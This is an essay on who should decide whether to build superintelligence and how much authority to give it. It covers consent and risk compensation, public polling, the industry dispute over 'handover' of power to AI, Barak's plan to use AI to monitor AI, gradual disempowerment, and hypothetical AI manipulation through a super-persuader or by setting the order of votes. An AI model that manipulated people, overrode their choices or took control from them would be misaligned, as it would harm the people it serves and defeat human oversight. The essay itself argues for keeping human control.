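The biologists paused their own research and had a specific task to complete before restarting it. A moratorium on superintelligence would be more likely to end if it specified in advance what researchers had to demonstrate. It could also expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed it, though developers might then just wait and buy chips. The October 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public support, but does not say who would judge whether they had been met.

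## Who would decide, before superintelligence and after it?

A ban that ends only when the public supports lifting it would give the public the final decision on superintelligence. A few companies decide now, and some of their employees think the work endangers everyone. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who works on supervising advanced models at Anthropic, says AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

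Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death that an industry may impose on the public for the good of society. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, is at least one in 100 a year, or at least 100 times that limit. His figure is a personal judgement, whereas regulators can often check theirs against accident records. Even so, a regulator would probably not license a chemical plant if the plant's own safety staff estimated the risk to be that high.

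### A patient can consent, but can a population?

Bostrom's heart patient hears the odds and decides for himself, but nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the risks of superintelligence. The comparison is still useful because medicine has fairly clear rules about who may accept a risk for whom.

The strictest rule requires each person's own consent. For superintelligence, this would give each of 8.2 billion people a veto, and small children and people in comas couldn't consent at all. It would also forbid most of modern life, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more workable rule, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can pass this test because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries.

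Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk from superintelligence, in fairness she should also share the benefits if it goes well. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers would consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when people couldn't be compensated for the harm because it would kill them. They add that governments shouldn't apply the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments.

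When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, compensating everyone in the world for a 1 per cent risk of death would take $130,000 a person, or about $1 quadrillion in total, roughly nine times annual global output. No company could pay this in advance. A successful one might pay it later, since one estimate puts the value of human-level AI at $10 quadrillion, but compensation for a 10 per cent risk would use up that entire amount. The calculation is crude, because officials use lower values in poorer countries and people usually demand disproportionately more as a risk grows.

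Compensation also doesn't replace consent. A surgeon who operated on a woman against her will and then paid her generously would still have assaulted her. But a woman dying of cancer could also complain that nobody asked her before delaying the cure. Doctors generally treat the two complaints differently. They can't operate on someone who refuses, but they can decline to do a dangerous experimental operation on someone who wants it. People who judge choices only by their results reject this distinction, though medical consent depends on it.

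A majority vote would let a population decide without giving everyone a veto. Sometimes people can only take a risk together, as Ladan and Laleh Bijani did in 2003. The Iranian twins, who were joined at the head, chose to have an operation that doctors had warned could kill one or both of them, and both died. It is reasonable to require unanimous agreement from two people, but not from billions. Democracies put shared risks, such as going to war or building nuclear power stations, to a vote or leave them to elected governments.

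But a majority's authority has limits. A majority has no right to take a kidney from an unwilling donor, however many patients are waiting. It also matters who is voting. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even a referendum there couldn't give permission on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan.

Expected benefit is the easiest ground to satisfy, because it requires only that people gain on average. In surgery, it gives a doctor a reason to recommend an operation but no right to perform it without the patient's consent. The exception is an unconscious patient, whom doctors treat in her best interests because they can't ask her. That exception doesn't cover superintelligence, because people can be asked about it. Its developers also stand to profit, whereas emergency doctors don't usually have a financial stake in the treatment. In a rapid transition, though, a government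 could claim that there was no time to ask, even if it had allowed the transition to move so fast.

The same difficulty applies to companies that choose to go slowly. Aidan Gomez, the founder of the AI company Cohere, asks in the Hindustan Times article whether a handful of dominant Silicon Valley firms should define the rules for the whole world. If these firms agreed to delay, their decision would also bind people waiting for cures, who have no vote in it.

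### What people have said

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in" without saying which public it means or how large a majority would be enough. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Roussel and colleagues note, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Signatures come only from people who already care about a subject, so polls are a better guide to everyone else:

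| Poll, all from 2025 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September to October | 2,000 US adults | 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January | 2,344 British adults | 60% would ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April to May | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly |
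| Pew Research Center, January to April | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI and 16% more excited than concerned |

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign against superintelligence, and campaigners can word poll questions to suit their cause. The American figure of 64 per cent combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. Gallup's result is more persuasive because its partner, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. However, Gallup asked about AI in general rather than superintelligence.

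Pew's survey was also about AI in general, but it is the only one of the four that includes poorer countries, where people might gain most from cheap goods and new medicines. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In the median country, 53 per cent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two governments with the most power over superintelligence.

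Public support in the United States and Britain in 2025 fell short of the Statement's standard. All four polls came before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. They also don't show what people would choose if someone explained the full trade-off between the chance of extinction and the deaths from delay, so they don't confirm Häggström's guess that few would accept even a 1 per cent risk.

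A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence before they vote, could give a more considered answer. Ireland used one on abortion, but about 19 months passed between its first meeting and the referendum of May 2018, by which time a two-year transition would be nearly over. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with treaties, which normally take years. They want governments either to become able to decide quickly or to slow AI until their ordinary procedures can keep up. Deciding quickly favours presidents and security agencies over parliaments and the public.

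### The dispute over handover

If people built a superintelligence that worked as intended, they would then have to decide how much authority to give it. Handover means deliberately giving AI systems the authority to make a society's main decisions, whereas a loss of control is involuntary.

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought people might eventually need to hand authority to AI, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* gives a stronger version, in which employees associated with Amodei agreed that people should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed its report.

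The best argument for handover is that advice alone can't deliver the largest benefits. Suppose a drug factory needs 90 days of design and 10 days of official approval. An AI system that finished the design instantly would cut the total from 100 days to 10, but saving any more time would require removing the officials. People also ignore good advice. Governments could nearly end extreme poverty for 0.3 per cent of world GDP and haven't done so, whereas a system in charge of their budgets could spend the money. It might also enforce a ban on biological weapons that rival governments would never trust one another to keep. Bostrom and colleagues have a similar policy aim. They want someone to be able to impose stability, perhaps through a single world authority or intensive surveillance, if countries' failure to cooperate would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

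But a system that could overrule voters to help the poor could overrule them about anything else. Societies already get some of the benefits of delegation without that risk. Many elected governments let central banks set interest rates, because officials who don't face elections can make unpopular decisions. Parliaments can still change the bank's mandate. Handing decisions to a superintelligent system would be much more dangerous if people couldn't take them back.

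Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he notes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He thinks that even if they were right, people should never give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to an AI. Mowshowitz checked this against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent, though a 2023 Anthropic slide came closer to the view Amodei denies.

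Amodei wants AI to do many complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he distinguishes these from governing people. That distinction is less clear in a welfare office than in a car. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and a caseworker needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take more than 100 full-time staff. An office with five could check fewer than one claim in 20, so in practice the system would govern the applicants whose claims go unchecked.

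Other industry leaders also reject a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that people should have more agency in the future. In Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian points out that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to intervene. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman says he and Brockman strongly disagree with a gradual handover, and that companies must guard against accidental transfers of control as well as intended ones.

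Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also rejects handover, according to Mowshowitz. But he does want to delegate alignment research to AI. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes his hope for a model "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". That authority is much narrower than governing, but it would still be very important, because such a model would help determine the aims of every system that came after it.

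Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has the most detailed plan for keeping people in charge. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI to monitor AI, and well-aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. Barak thinks that companies aren't on course to achieve this. Doing so would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies reject handover but have no real alternative except not building superintelligence.

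Competition might hand control to AI systems without anyone having approved it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines such a case in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views. In his scenario, a company's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest its money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it. Once rivals do the same, the whole market might serve machines' demands as much as people's.

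Ball opposes this outcome and calls his own position "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects to his remedies, which it says include restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. These measures would keep people in control, but only a small number of them.

### How would a superintelligence know what people need?

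A superintelligence would need some way to learn what to aim for, whether it governs or only advises. Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, argues in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (2026) that AI can recognise patterns but cannot decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. He may be underestimating later systems, but his point about democracy doesn't depend on AI lacking this ability, because people might want to make such choices themselves even if a machine chose well.

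People's answers can be a misleading guide to their needs, even though asking them is the obvious method. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. The economist Amartya Sen reports that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although the widows were generally more deprived. Sen attributes the difference to the women having learned not to think of their own hardship as a complaint. A system that used these answers to decide who needed a doctor would have given priority to the men.

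A superintelligence could also influence the answers. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Because consent given to such a system would mean very little, they suggest it might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of her own, but she would then have to trust that adviser.

Voting gives people power over the result, but it can fail even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose three equally large groups of villagers can afford only one project:

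| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinic | Well | School |
| Centre | Well | School | Clinic |
| South | School | Clinic | Well |

Two-thirds of the voters prefer the clinic to the well, two-thirds prefer the well to the school, and two-thirds prefer the school to the clinic. If they vote first between the clinic and the well, the clinic wins and then loses to the school. In the same way, the clinic wins if they start with the well and the school, and the well wins if they start with the school and the clinic. An AI system that set the order of the votes could therefore choose any of the three outcomes while following the majority in every vote.

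Bostrom and colleagues point out that if AI systems gained the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered people. Societies would have to deny some AI systems an equal vote, limit copying, or let whoever could afford the most copies win elections.

Yudkowsky proposed a third method in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. This could correct for the widows' low expectations, but it could also override a person's actual choices. For example, a Jehovah's Witness might refuse a blood transfusion that she will die without. A system might predict that if she knew more, she would lose her faith and want the blood. If it acted on that prediction, it would meet her need for health by overriding her autonomy.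 She couldn't easily argue with the prediction, because it would be about a version of her that had never existed. Perhaps people's better-informed selves would all want the system to respect real refusals, but only the system could check whether they would.

All three methods fail less badly if people can complain and change the decision later. The widows' daughters might learn to expect more, and the villagers could build the well next year.

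### Losing a say without a handover

Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for letting people take part in politics. Participation brings in information, makes leaders consider more people's interests, and may be valuable in itself. A superintelligence might gather the information and represent the interests better than voters could. If so, they suggest, people might come to think it "quaint and perverse" to insist on taking part when it only made the results worse.

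The third reason is stronger than that under a theory of needs, because Max-Neef counts participation as a need and Gough includes it in critical autonomy. Rulers could anticipate a population's every wish and still leave its need for participation unmet.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over decisions without any takeover, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Workers have influence partly because employers and governments need them. The paper extends this reasoning to consumers, because companies need customers, and to culture, because ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others. A company that earns most of its money from other companies' AI systems can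 lobby for laws that suit those systems, and AI-written media can persuade voters that the laws are sensible.

The argument describes a mechanism but not its strength. Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, since governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and political scientists have found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil and has remained one, so institutions built beforehand may survive. People could also ask their own AI assistants to warn them and argue on their behalf. This would help only if they acted on the warnings, and in Ball's example the company that keeps its human managers loses to the one that doesn't.

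### Freedom from want

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (a Bulgarian reprint), the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein imagines a red button that Americans could choose to press. Pressing it would make China by far the most powerful country in the world and Americans richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but Americans could never get their power back. Klein thinks many people in the AI industry hope for a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. Some readers would refuse only because the other party is China, but the example still separates the wish for prosperity from the wish for control.

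In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom examines what people would do with such prosperity. He distinguishes losing one's job from a deeper redundancy, in which all effort becomes unnecessary. Someone who no longer has to work might take up the piano or spend more time with her children. But if a device could give her the skill overnight and a robot could raise her children better than she could, she might wonder why she should bother.

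Bostrom nevertheless thinks life could be very good. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would even remain natural, because they depend on who does the work. For example, a grandson would still have reason to tend his grandmother's grave himself, even if a robot could do it.

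These answers address the fear of boredom well, and Klein adds that people have always been good at finding things to do. The answers are less helpful with the loss of political power. Members of a chess club can change the rules of their tournament, but that gives them no influence over the system that supplies their electricity.

Advocates of superintelligence can reply that poverty and illness already deprive people of autonomy. A woman who spends four hours a day carrying water has little time to study or go to a political meeting, and if machines piped the water she could do both. This argument is serious and fits Gough's account of autonomy. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball writes that no amount of growth is worth losing long-run individual autonomy, but the woman carrying water might fairly answer that she has had very little autonomy so far.

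A trial in the United States gives a small indication of how people use such freedom. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group received $50. The first group worked only about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent much of the extra time on leisure. But the payments were temporary and the people around them still had jobs, so the trial can't show how people would live if nobody had a job.

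Prosperity could therefore give people more control over their own lives while leaving them less over their society. Bostrom and colleagues think most people care more about the first, and would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. Keeping people comfortable might also require very little generosity from whoever was in charge. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its present size, 5 per cent of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year. But if people couldn't remove the ruler who paid them, they would be free to choose how to spend that money only for as long as the ruler allowed it.

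None of Bostrom and colleagues' 12 policy aims requires that the public have a say. They treat consent, legitimacy and participation as principles that people may have to re-examine, and in some cases protect more carefully. Two of their aims would still count against a permanent handover, which are to prevent power from becoming more concentrated than necessary and to let people adapt laws and norms as circumstances change.

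People could pursue both aims by giving AI systems authority over particular matters for fixed periods, with each grant expiring unless people renewed it. They would also have to keep the skills needed to take over. For example, a country that put an AI system in charge of its power grid for five years could take back control only if it still had engineers who knew how to run the grid.
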